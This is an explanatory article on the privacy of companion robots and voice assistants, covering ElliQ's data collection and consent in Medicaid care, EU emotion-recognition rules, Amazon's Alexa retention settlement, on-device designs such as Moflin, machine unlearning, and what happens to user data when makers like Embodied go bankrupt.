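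New York State's Office for the Aging began piloting ElliQ in 2022. In 2026 Washington State agreed to pay for the robot through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports that Dor Skuler, Intuition Robotics' chief executive, calls this a national first for a social robot. Users in Washington must have a case manager, and they lease the robot for free.

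Some users value the robot. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has had his for about four years. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he felt like a dummy talking to it at first, but that "it's like you have somebody living with you". He sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

The statistics are harder to interpret. According to Fortune (2023), the New York agency's acting director said that 95 per cent of users reported feeling less lonely. WAMC (2023), a public radio station, and ICAA (2023), an association for the active-ageing industry, both reported a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness, which is a much stronger claim. The first figure includes people who felt only slightly less lonely, so it does not show how far loneliness fell. The pilot involved more than 800 people, but ICAA described its wellbeing data as unpublished. Without a comparison group,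 nobody can tell how much of the change came from the robot.

ElliQ users in New York averaged 33.6 interactions with the robot a day, or more than 12,000 a year. Many were probably trivial, such as questions about the weather, but together they form a detailed record of a person's days.

### What ElliQ collects and who can see it

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) says that cameras and microphones monitor the area around the robot to determine whether the user is nearby and whether to start talking. A ring of light shows when the microphone is on. The company may collect text, sound and video from conversations, along with location, sleeping habits, medication and blood pressure readings. The policy says in capital letters that users don't have to provide any personal or health information, but later says that to register they must disclose their date of birth, family members,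 living situation and "certain health conditions".

Relatives can see some of this. A user's primary contact receives updates such as how the person slept or is feeling, according to Intuition Robotics' *What can I do as an ElliQ contact?* A company press release says caregivers can also use an app to monitor how much the person uses the robot and to set goals for them. What a caseworker sees is less clear. The company's brochure for Washington's case managers, *Helping your clients stay healthy at home with ElliQ* (2026), says that the robot "turns care plans into daily action" but doesn't mention what the robot reports back. However, The Robot Report describes a record of each user's "independence curve" that can go to Medicaid or long-term care providers.

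*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's code of ethics and related documents. According to the paper, the team debated during development whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have a claim on the data. Skuler called this a question of the AI's loyalty, and the team decided in favour of the user. In the code, the company promises that users will have "complete control" of their data, which will be shared only with "explicit and specific permission". The analysis is not an independent check on what happens to the data, because Skuler and the company's product lead are among its seven authors and it examines what the company wrote for its developers and the public.

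The privacy policy is much looser than the code. Using the robot counts as agreeing to the policy, which falls well short of specific permission. Some suppliers may use the data for their own internal purposes. The company may also disclose personal information without notice in an emergency, or when it believes in good faith that this would protect someone's rights, property or safety, including its own. It keeps personal data for at least six years after someone stops using the service, unless they withdraw consent and notify customer support. Assaf Gad, the company's chief strategy officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that users can ask ElliQ to forget details or ask the company to delete their data, and that the company will never sell the data.

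There is a similar mismatch over HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records. Intuition Robotics says on its website that it is "HIPAA compliant", but according to its policy, the law does not apply to ElliQ and the company makes its best reasonable efforts to follow it. Both can be true, but someone who reads "compliant" will probably think she has the same legal protection as at her doctor's, which a voluntary promise doesn't provide. HIPAA may apply where Medicaid supplies the robot, because the law also binds contractors that handle medical records for a health plan.

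### Saying no to someone you depend on

In principle, a Washington client can refuse ElliQ, or return it later and have it collected for free, according to Intuition Robotics' *Check your eligibility now*. But returning the robot doesn't delete the data. Unless she also withdraws her consent, the six-year retention period starts only when she returns it.

European regulators doubt that employees can usually give the free consent the GDPR requires, because refusing an employer may have consequences. A caseworker's suggestion can put the same pressure on a client. Even if she doesn't believe that her home help depends on accepting the robot, she may want to seem cooperative to the person who reviews her case. The independence curve gives her another reason to be careful about what she says. If she fears a nursing home, she may tell the robot that she slept well and ate a proper lunch. If she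 fears losing hours of help, she may say the opposite. The Cambridge academics worried about this kind of performance, and here it could affect where she lives or how much help she gets.

It would be unfair to assume that people who rely on public care can never validly consent, because this would deny them a companion that better-off people can buy. It makes more sense to ask what they would lose by refusing. Axelsson and colleagues recommend that people be able to opt out of a wellbeing robot without risking their access to other support. A letter from the agency confirming that a client's care hours don't depend on accepting ElliQ would probably do more to protect her freedom to refuse than a longer consent form.

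Someone also has to explain the robot to the person who will use it. Washington State's Department of Social and Health Services has a policy on assistive technology for people with developmental disabilities that requires case managers to discuss how a device could affect the client's privacy through video, tracking and data storage. The client must then consent to receiving the device. The same conversation would be worth having with every older person offered ElliQ, and preferably repeating after a month, when they know what they tend to tell it.

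### When the user can no longer follow the explanation

Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ for isolated older people, unlike the robotic seal PARO, which is intended for people with dementia. But people keep companion robots for years, and someone who understood the terms at 84 may no longer understand them at 88. Capacity also depends on the decision. A woman with early dementia may know that she wants company in the evening but not understand that a recording of her voice is stored on a server.

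Usually, somebody else decides on the person's behalf. In the Washington policy on assistive technology, "client" includes a legal representative, within the limits of that representative's authority. With a companion robot, though, the representative may well be the daughter who receives the updates. She would then be agreeing to her own access on her mother's behalf. She may be the right person to decide whether her mother has a robot, but somebody without access to the app should decide how much the daughter sees.

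People who can't give informed consent can still object. If a man with dementia keeps turning the robot to face the wall, or shouts at it to be quiet, his carers should treat that as a refusal, even if his representative has consented. Berlinger and colleagues report that ElliQ reminds users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. These reminders are honest and worth giving, but they don't help users understand where their data goes.

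### What should the robot tell other people?

Even a user who fully understands what a robot records may not want her family to know all of it. In *What should a robot disclose about me?*, a study from the Honda Research Institute, Dietrich, Krüger and Weisswange (2023) asked 155 people what a robot should reveal about its user to visitors. Participants watched an animated video about David, an older man who lives alone with a robot called Natsu. They then read about 15 situations each in which David had a visitor and Natsu could help David by revealing something about him. For each situation, they chose the most appropriate of four responses. The examples below are based on an imagined situation in which David can't find his blood pressure medication.

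| Response | What Natsu might do | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Tell the visitor which medication David is looking for | 21% |
| Abstracted | Mention only that he is looking for something | 44% |
| Non-verbal | Show a symbol on its eye screens | 18% |
| No behaviour | Keep quiet | 17% |

People were more willing to let Natsu speak openly to family than to friends or near-strangers, and they made no significant distinction between the last two. They were most willing to let it discuss entertainment, such as a cinema visit, then health, and least willing to let it discuss David's activities and emotions, including happy ones. Yet when asked directly, they ranked health as the most sensitive topic. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that people also consider what a disclosure will achieve. A visitor who hears about lost tablets can help look for them, but it's less obvious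 what a neighbour should do on hearing that David was sad after a phone call.

The results have a serious limitation for elder care. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were under 30, and none was over 64. They were deciding for a fictional old man who, according to the video, was in favour of having the robot. Older people in his position might be much less willing to let the robot discuss them with their children, or might not mind at all.

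Still, designers can use the popularity of the vague answer. ElliQ's contacts can receive updates on how the user is feeling, which is among the information participants were most reluctant to see disclosed. A message such as "Your mother would like a call" may achieve as much as "Your mother has felt low since Tuesday", and it lets her decide what to say during the call.

### When someone may be in danger

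Vague information is not enough if the user has fallen or is talking about suicide. Therapists face the same conflict between confidentiality and safety, and normally explain at the outset when they would break confidence. Under ElliQ's policy, the company may share personal information in an emergency but is not obliged to, so users can't rely on it either to keep their information private or to get them help.

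The second Cambridge trial had a clearer procedure, but an unkind one. If software detected inappropriate content, a category that included self-harm, QT was to say "I found your answer very inappropriate", end the session and call a researcher. Calling a researcher was right, but an employee who has just admitted to thoughts of hurting herself should not hear that her answer was inappropriate. It might stop her from telling anyone else. Outside a trial, there may also be no researcher to call.

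Medical staff and caregivers can disagree about how far monitoring should go. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff were concerned for the person's dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming as soon as it was asked to. Caregivers saw the observation as a necessary part of their duty. The researchers used these findings to design software that analyses the movement of joints instead of storing the camera's images.

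Some people want no camera in the bathroom at all, and some alerts need much less data than a camera records. Hyodol, a doll that South Korean local authorities give to older people living alone, can alert a care worker when its sensor has detected no movement for a long time, without anyone listening to what the owner tells the doll. To respond to talk of suicide, a robot has to process the user's words, but it could first ask her whom to call, and pass on the warning without the transcript. Before she first confides in the robot, she should know what would make it call someone without her agreement.

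### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives employees a protection that care users mostly lack. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The act, unlike the GDPR, doesn't require such data to be capable of identifying anyone, so measurements of a face or a tone of voice can qualify, but written words don't. A robot may not infer from an employee's voice that she is miserable, but the ban doesn't stop it from inferring this from a transcript. This is a large gap, because language models can infer so much from text. The act also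 distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, and it allows software to detect a smile as long as it doesn't infer that the person is happy.

In the second Cambridge trial, QT rated employees' faces as positive or negative on their employer's premises. Britain is outside the EU, and the act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. But a company that sold the same coach to employers in Paris would probably be breaking the law. It could hardly rely on the medical exception, which the guidelines limit to therapeutic uses. Under the guidelines, a system for detecting burnout or depression at work, for example, is still prohibited. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not general stress monitoring. The company's simplest solution would be to remove the face reading and let the coach respond to what people say.

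Elsewhere, including in private homes, emotion recognition from biometric data is generally legal, but the act classes it as high-risk. Makers will have to assess and reduce the risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. That duty would probably apply to a care service that supplied such a robot, but not to someone who bought one for their own private use.

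The guidelines also distinguish between employees and other people. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. By the same reasoning, a robot in a nursing home could analyse a resident's face for emotions but not the face of the nurse beside her, even though the resident lives with the robot and so spends more time around it than the nurse does.

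## Alexa's stored recordings and designs that keep less

By default, Intuition Robotics keeps an ElliQ user's data for at least six years after she gives up the robot. The main American enforcement case on how long a company may keep what people say at home began in May 2023, when the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's conversations with Alexa, its smart-speaker voice assistant, for longer than the law allows. It also accused Amazon of keeping data that parents had asked it to delete.

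People mostly use Alexa for music, timers and quick questions, so a recording from an Echo speaker usually reveals less than one from a companion robot. But the law is the same for both. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers online services aimed at children under 13, including a robot that sends a child's voice to a server.

### What Amazon kept

The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), written on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reports that more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders. Whenever a child spoke to Alexa, Amazon saved the recording and a transcript and linked both to the child's profile. By default, it kept them forever, even if the child had not used Alexa for years.

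Parents could ask Amazon to delete recordings, but until mid-2019 it deleted only the audio. It kept many of the transcripts in other databases and continued using them to improve its products. Parents could not tell, because the "play" button and the text both disappeared from the screen. Location data from the Alexa app also remained after users asked Amazon to delete it, apparently because of bad engineering. Amazon found the fault in February 2018, wrongly treated it as fixed that October, and was still discovering undeleted copies in early 2022. For about a year from August 2018, 30,000 employees could access users' voice recordings, and roughly half of them had no business reason to.

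Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to respond to their commands, to let parents review them, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government answered that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to respond, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping it forever. The point about responding is hard to dispute, but the government asserted its claim about speech recognition without really arguing for it. Children speak differently from adults, so software trained on few children's recordings will misunderstand children more often. But Amazon could have asked for volunteers, and it didn't need every child's words filed under the child's name.

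### The settlement

A federal court approved a settlement that July, according to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Amazon publicly denied breaking the law. It said it had worked with the FTC before launching the children's service. One reason it gave for keeping recordings until parents deleted them was to let parents see how their children used Alexa. It also pointed out that customers could set Alexa to delete recordings automatically after three or 18 months, or not to save them at all. Amazon had introduced automatic deletion in September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it.

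According to the complaint, Amazon earns more than $380 billion a year in revenue, so the $25 million penalty equalled about 35 minutes of it, or $31 for each child's profile. The deletion terms in the Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) probably matter more. When a child's profile has been unused for 18 months, Amazon must delete the child's personal information within 90 days of identifying the profile as inactive, unless a parent asks to keep the information or the child uses the profile again. Amazon must also honour requests to delete recordings, transcripts and location data. It may not use deleted data to build or improve any "data product", a term that includes models and inferences, but it may keep using products it had already built.

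### Recordings made by accident

Adults have sued Amazon too, in a class action that produced a mixed ruling in March 2026. The case is largely about false wakes, when an Echo mistakes some other sound for its wake word and starts recording. Judge Robert Lasnik of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington gave the figures in *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A device checks for the wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wrongly detects it in about one check in a million. That produces one to three false wakes a month, or roughly one in every hundred recordings. These figures imply that a typical device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day.

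Lasnik dismissed the consumer-protection claims. Amazon had disclosed that false wakes happen. He was willing to assume that its promises about deletion were misleading, but none of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete anything. They also offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they complained of, so they couldn't show that these had caused them any loss. On this reasoning, a misleading privacy policy carries less legal risk for a company if customers don't read it.

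People who lived with an Echo but had not set it up did better. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and registered theirs. Lasnik held that she implicitly agreed to be recorded when she spoke to Alexa, but not when a conversation with her husband happened to trigger the device. She can pursue her claim under Washington's wiretapping law over false wakes from before she sued in 2021. After that, she knew about them and kept living with the device, so she had consented under the state law. Another plaintiff, Michael McNealy, lost because he had bought an Echo with his wife and let her register it for both of them. Claims by residents of Florida and Maryland also continue, and the court has not yet decided whether Amazon broke any wiretapping law.

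The ruling gives a robot's bystanders some protection, but they can lose it by finding out what the robot does. A wife who learns that her husband's robot sometimes records them by accident may have to persuade him to get rid of it or be treated as having consented. Robots could also record by accident more often than smart speakers do. Having to say a wake word interrupts a long conversation, so makers may prefer to have the robot detect when someone is talking to it, and it will sometimes be wrong.

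### What the children's rule now requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule after the Amazon case and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, according to its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The old rule already let companies keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary, a provision Amazon allegedly broke. The current text, in the eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, also bars them from keeping it indefinitely, so Amazon's old default would now break the rule regardless of what was necessary. Companies must publish a written policy that gives their purposes for collecting the data, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it.

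The rule still doesn't limit retention to a set number of days. *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, by the law firm Fenwick, suggests that a company with a business need may be able to keep data for a stated period after the child last used the service. If so, a child who talks to a robot from age five to twelve could build up seven years of recordings before that period began.

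A recording of a child's voice already counted as personal information under COPPA. The amendments add biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone, and White & Case's *Unpacking the FTC’s COPPA amendments* (2025) lists voiceprints, facial templates and faceprints among the examples. A robot maker therefore can't avoid the rule by deleting the sound and keeping the pattern that tells one child from another. The American rule applies if the pattern can be used to identify the child, whereas Article 9 of the GDPR applies only if the company is using it to do so.

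Data Protection Report's *FTC’s COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) explains that the FTC also addressed AI training in the commentary it published with the rule. The FTC does not regard giving a child's data to other companies to train AI as integral to a service, so parents who agree to the robot have not agreed to this sharing. The limits on retention matter more for a company that trains its own models, because it isn't giving the data to anyone.

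A company may record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer a request, deletes it immediately and collects no other personal information. A toy that answers questions about dinosaurs might qualify, but a companion that remembers the child's name would not.

### How the risk grows with time

Suppose there is a constant 2 per cent chance each year that outsiders get into a company's server and read what is there. The chance that a remark stored there stays safe for *t* years is then 0.98ᵗ, and the chance that it is exposed is 1 − 0.98ᵗ. The chance of exposure is about 0.17 per cent over 30 days and about 18 per cent over ten years, which is about 110 times as high.

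| How long the company keeps each remark | Chance that outsiders read a given remark | Share of ten years' conversations still on the server at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.17% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 18 months | 3.0% | 15% |
| 10 years | 18% | 100% |

If the company deletes recordings after a month, an intruder finds a month of someone's conversations instead of a decade of them. The company's chance of at least one break-in in ten years is still 18 per cent. The last column assumes that the user talks to the robot about equally often throughout.

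The 2 per cent figure is only for illustration. A company that left its server as open as Energize Lab did would face a far higher risk, and a large archive may attract more attackers than a small one. The longer a company keeps recordings, the more likely it also is to go bankrupt, change its privacy policy or receive a warrant while it still holds them, none of which involves a breach.

### Keeping speech on the device

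A company can't lose or sell recordings that it never receives. Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed the sound on the speaker. Amazon then withdrew it, saying that Alexa's new generative AI features rely on the company's cloud servers. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, the setting worked on three models, only in the United States and only in English, and Amazon said that fewer than 0.03 per cent of customers used it. That figure is a poor measure of demand, because most customers didn't own a speaker that offered the setting.

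Owners can still choose "Don't save recordings". BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that Amazon then receives the sound but deletes it after processing, and Alexa stops recognising individual voices. The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) adds that this choice disables personalisation. Customers who want privacy therefore lose Alexa's ability to recognise them by voice, although in principle a device could store a voice pattern locally without saving any recordings on a server.

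Casio's Moflin works roughly like that, if the company's description is right. Moflin is a furry robot pet that responds with sounds and gestures but doesn't talk. When it hears someone, it converts the voice into a digital pattern, groups similar patterns and treats a frequent speaker as its owner. It does not turn speech into text. It has no Wi-Fi and connects to a phone app over Bluetooth. In *MofLife App & AI*, Casio says the data stay on the robot unless the owner uploads them through the app.

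Casio's *Moflin Privacy Policy* (2025) is less reassuring. It lists "parameterized voice data" and counts of how often someone touches, shakes or speaks to the robot among the data collected from it automatically. An owner who installs the app could reasonably be unsure what she has chosen to upload. An independent tester could resolve part of that uncertainty by recording what the app transmits. Casio may also transfer personal data in a merger or bankruptcy.

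Casio states that it collects no biometric information, and its guide calls the voice data "non-identifiable". But Moflin uses the voice pattern to recognize its owner, as a voiceprint does. The policy says the app is not meant for anyone under 18, while the guide recommends Moflin as a companion for children. The policy also contains an unfilled template placeholder, "[list data elements needed to search and verify identity]", where it should tell Californians what to include in a deletion request.

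Casio's Moflin protects its owner's words well because it never understands them. A robot that asks a woman how she has slept since her sister died needs to understand what she says. It could do everything from speech recognition to the spoken reply on board, without a connection. When a maker advertises local processing, as the makers of the children's robot Moxie did, buyers should ask which of these steps it covers. If it covers all of them and the memory stays on the robot too, her words are about as private as a diary. The company can't read them, but a relative, a thief or a second-hand buyer might. Casio doesn't encrypt the data stored on Moflin, though it says that only the app can access them. A memory stored only on the robot is also lost if the robot breaks.

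### Measurements that reveal more than words

Some designs send data to a server but store measurements instead of recordings. This stops an employee or intruder from listening to someone cry. But measurements of a face can sometimes identify the person, as Hasan and colleagues warned, and even simple counts can be revealing. A log of when an owner speaks to her robot could show that she is awake at four every morning.

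*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, by Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, gives a more embarrassing example. In the videos they made for an experiment, a robot assisting a human coach has access to data from the client's activity tracker. Without any audio or video recordings, the robot links a raised heart rate and increased movement on Tuesday night to "date night" in the calendar, and tells the coach that this might indicate an intimate activity.

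### Deciding who may hear a memory

The robot in those videos had legitimate access to the data but told someone else about it. Confidant, a program for conversational robots, is meant to prevent this. *CONFIDANT* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot called Misty that overhears a girl named Barbara on the phone, planning to sneak out to a party. That evening her father asks Misty whether it has seen her.

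Confidant first transcribes what Misty heard and uses voice recognition to count the participants. Other software identifies the topic and whether the tone was positive or negative, and searches for phrases such as "Don't tell anyone this". The word count serves as a measure of detail. The robot already has data on its location and how the people are related. Confidant then compares these seven features with a set of rules. Each matching rule adds weight to low, moderate or high control, and the level with the greatest weight determines whether Misty may tell the father and in how much detail.

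The rules came from a survey in which 174 people judged how private various conversations were. An algorithm looked for combinations of features that tended to go with each level of privacy. In a second study, 95 people compared a robot that used Confidant with one that had no privacy controls. They judged the Confidant robot more aware of privacy, more socially aware and more trustworthy, but this was a weak test because the other robot would repeat anything to anyone.

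Some of the features are crude. Length, for example, is a poor guide to sensitivity, since "I'm pregnant" is only two words long. The speech recognition also got about 13 words in 100 wrong on a standard test, and a robot that missed the "don't" in "don't tell anyone" would take the request to mean the opposite. Current language models would handle both problems much better, but the family, more than an algorithm, should decide whether Misty keeps Barbara's secret if Barbara might be in danger.

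The system also limits only what the robot repeats to other people, so the company can still store everything. Tang and colleagues used Google's online services to transcribe speech and detect its tone and topic, so Barbara's phone call would reach Google before Confidant had decided that it was private.

### Switches, lights and requests for permission

Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes a button on the Echo that disconnects the power to its microphones and turns on a red light. The owner doesn't have to trust Amazon's software to stop listening, and visitors can see the light. P13, who suspected that Jibo's cameras came on every six hours, might have worried less with a switch like that. But the switch doesn't affect recordings already on a server, and a robot with its microphones off can't hear a call for help.

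People seem to want such controls. In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans about a household robot that combined features from five real products, including Energize Lab's Eilik. The participants expected physical privacy controls and some sign of when the robot was collecting data. For a child's robot, they wanted complete control over the data and preferred that the robot ask permission each time it used the data. They all owned smart home devices and had used chatbots, but about half had never heard of a "social robot", so they were mostly describing what they expected to want.

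Someone who talks to a robot dozens of times a day, as many ElliQ users do, will soon tire of being asked every time and stop paying attention to the questions. The robot could instead ask only when information is about to reach somebody new, such as a daughter or a doctor.

The experiment by Nilgar and colleagues supports this. They showed 200 people four versions of the coaching video and asked how appropriately the robot had handled privacy and how far they trusted it. In two versions, the robot asked the client beforehand whether it could share all of its findings with the coach, only certain items or none. Viewers rated these versions significantly higher on both counts. Explaining what the robot had learned, without offering control, made no significant difference.

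The client in the videos always chose "all", so viewers approved of being asked even though the coach still heard about the date night. This may be reasonable, since a client who could have refused is in a better position than one who couldn't. But a company could also use a permission screen to win trust without collecting or sharing any less. Real clients might choose differently when the date night was their own, so the study would be worth repeating with them.

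Timed deletion requires much less effort from people if it is the default. But it can leave behind whatever software has copied or computed from the recording, including any profile. After the Amazon case, the Federal Trade Commission advised other businesses to delete backups and files in separate databases as well.

### What a trained model keeps

Deletion becomes even harder once a company has trained a model on the data. During training, software gives the model an example, measures its error and slightly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to reduce that error. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the effect of one child's recording mixes with that of every later example. Deleting the original file doesn't change the weights, and the recording's effect isn't stored in a single place where it could be erased.

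One recording usually has very little influence on a model trained on it, but language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A model trained on what people told their robots could conceivably repeat some of it to a stranger.

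The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the person's data, which can be very expensive. Researchers in machine unlearning look for cheaper ways to get the same result. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues divided the data into parts, trained a separate model on each and combined their answers, so a deletion meant retraining only one model. A company has to plan for this method from the start, and the method is poorly suited to a single large language model.

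Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but the material may still remain in it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21 per cent of what they were meant to forget. When the models were compressed by storing each weight less precisely, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Developers use the same kind of compression to fit language models onto small devices, including robots.

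In 2026, quicker methods of removing the influence of someone's data from a model are still judged against retraining the model without that data, and a company can't easily prove that such a removal has worked. Amazon's settlement avoided this problem by letting the company keep the models it had already built. The Federal Trade Commission was stricter with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. Its proposed order, announced the same day as the Amazon case, required Ring to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

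A robot's maker can instead store what the robot learns about its owner as notes in a database and never train the language model on her conversations. Deleting a note then works, because the model no longer receives it.

### The case for a robot that remembers

One way to avoid all these problems would be to build robots that forget everything when a conversation ends, like the NAO that lonely students talked to using made-up numbers to identify themselves. But many users would lose a good deal. A woman whose sister has died would have to explain the death again whenever the robot asked about her family. Someone who has once managed to talk about an assault may not want to describe it again because the robot kept no record. A robot without memory also couldn't detect that its owner had stopped going to the choir she used to mention every week.

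Stored data can also help a robot understand people. Tesoriero had created a voice profile to help Alexa recognize her accent. The people for whom speech recognition works worst, such as children and those whose speech has changed after a stroke, probably have the most to gain from a device that keeps some record of how they talk. Some families also like having the recordings. When the Amazon settlement was announced, Tessa Gorman, then the acting US attorney in Seattle, acknowledged that parents might treasure them but said the choice should be theirs.

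These are good reasons to keep some data, but they seldom justify keeping all of it. A note such as "Her sister died in October" is enough to spare a user from repeating the story, and a voice pattern stored on the robot may be enough to recognise her. Neither requires a company to keep years of recordings. She may also want to delete the note one day and talk to a robot that has no record of the death.

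Accountability is a stronger reason to keep full records. If a robot tells a child to do something dangerous, the parents will need to show what it said. The same applies if someone tampers with a robot, which Azdoufal showed was possible with Eiliko. Nobody can tell in advance which conversation will matter, and a company that deletes recordings quickly may be deleting evidence against itself. Lasnik held that deciding whether Tesoriero's false wakes had captured private conversations would require analysing the recordings one by one, and there might be none left to analyse if Amazon had deleted them all after 30 days.

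One possible compromise is an encrypted log that is kept for a fixed period, say a year, and to which the user holds the key. The company would keep only a hash, a short code computed from the log that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The user could then prove what the robot had said, and the company couldn't read the log without the key. This works for an adult who keeps her key safe, but a child's key would presumably go to the parents, who could then read anything the child had said about them.

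## Moxie and Character.AI: user data when a company fails

Parents who bought Moxie, a robot meant to teach children social and emotional skills, held a roughly similar key. It was supposed to stop even the robot's maker, Embodied, from linking recordings to a particular child. In December 2024, Embodied announced it was closing. A failing company may soon have no staff to keep its promises, and what people told its product may be among the few things it can still sell.

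Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters run by language models, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered nearly everything it owned for sale, including users' chats. It doesn't make robots, but American bankruptcy law treats a robot company's data the same way, and the case has produced hundreds of pages of court papers.

### What left the robot

Embodied launched Moxie in 2020 at $1,500. The company said that 90 per cent of processing would happen on the robot and that camera images would stay there, as Ackerman reported in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. Embodied said that anything sent to the cloud would be anonymised with a key that a parent chose.

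A robot can do nine-tenths of its computing on board and still send out everything it hears, because analysing video takes a great deal of computation and sending a child's sentence to a server takes almost none. Moxie sent out the child's speech. According to Embodied's *Children's Privacy Statement* (2021), Google turned the sound into text and deleted the recording, and Embodied could then store the transcript for 18 months. Video stayed on the robot, but software there converted it into measurements of the child's expressions, which Embodied could store for the same period. The company also collected data on whether the child hugged the robot.

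The statement is harder to reconcile with the launch claim about images. Moxie took pictures of its main user to recognise the child, and stored them in encrypted form in the cloud. One paragraph says both that Embodied had access to the pictures but couldn't link them to a user, and that it had no access to them but could link them. This may be bad drafting, but a parent who read the whole statement carefully would not have known which was true.

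Mozilla's *Moxie Robot* (2023), a consumer privacy review, reports that by November 2023 pictures no longer left the robot, though data computed from them did. However, OpenAI had joined Google as a recipient of user data. When Embodied's own language software had no answer, part of the transcript could go to OpenAI for one. Embodied said that neither company stored the information.

The robot then cost $800 on sale, and a parent who withdrew consent would disable it. Mozilla thought this gave parents little choice. It also doubted that a young child could follow Embodied's advice never to give personal information without a parent's permission. The advice is odd for a robot designed to talk about friends and bullying. A child who mentions her school, her teacher and her brother's name has identified herself in the transcript, even if the company files it under a code number.

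### A promise to delete

Embodied closed because its lead investor withdrew from a funding round at the last minute. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company told families that Moxie would probably stop working within days because its main features could not run without the cloud. Embodied offered no refunds but provided a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

The company also promised to delete all personal data securely when it dissolved. Two answers further down, it said that any buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it under the buyer's own privacy policy, so the promise of deletion applied only if nobody bought the company.

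Embodied may well have deleted everything, but families had no good way to check and had to rely on the word of a company that was about to close. The notice gave no date for the deletion and named no auditor. Parents needed the Moxie app or their recovery key to see or delete transcripts, but the app was due to shut down with the service, and there would be no support staff to answer anyone who wrote in with a key. Even a working app would have been weak evidence of deletion, since Alexa's transcripts disappeared from parents' screens while Amazon still had them.

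The encryption might have protected the children's data better than the promise to erase it. A file that only a parent can unlock is of little use to a buyer, a former employee or a thief, and nobody has to trust the company to erase it. Embodied seems to have intended something like this for the pictures, but its staff could read the transcripts of what the children had said.

### Personal data as property

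When an American company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes part of an estate, which the company or a trustee manages for the benefit of the creditors. Customer records generally count as property. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the company sell its assets with the court's approval, often "free and clear", meaning the buyer doesn't take on most of the seller's debts or the claims against it.

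Congress added a special rule for personal data in 2005, after the bankruptcy of Toysmart, an online toy shop. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information, which included children's names and birthdays, but then tried to sell it. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the customer list destroyed.

The rule applies if, on the day the company files for bankruptcy, its privacy policy prohibits transferring personal information to outsiders. The company may then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves it after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed and a hearing held. To approve a sale, the judge must consider its circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

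The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, selects the ombudsman, who is an independent expert. The ombudsman tells the judge how the sale could harm or benefit customers and suggests ways to reduce the harm, but can't veto the sale. Less sensitive services can get an ombudsman too. In 2025 the US Trustee chose one for the sale of a job-search company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Reviewer Will Monitor CareerBuilder + Monster Asset Sale* (2025).

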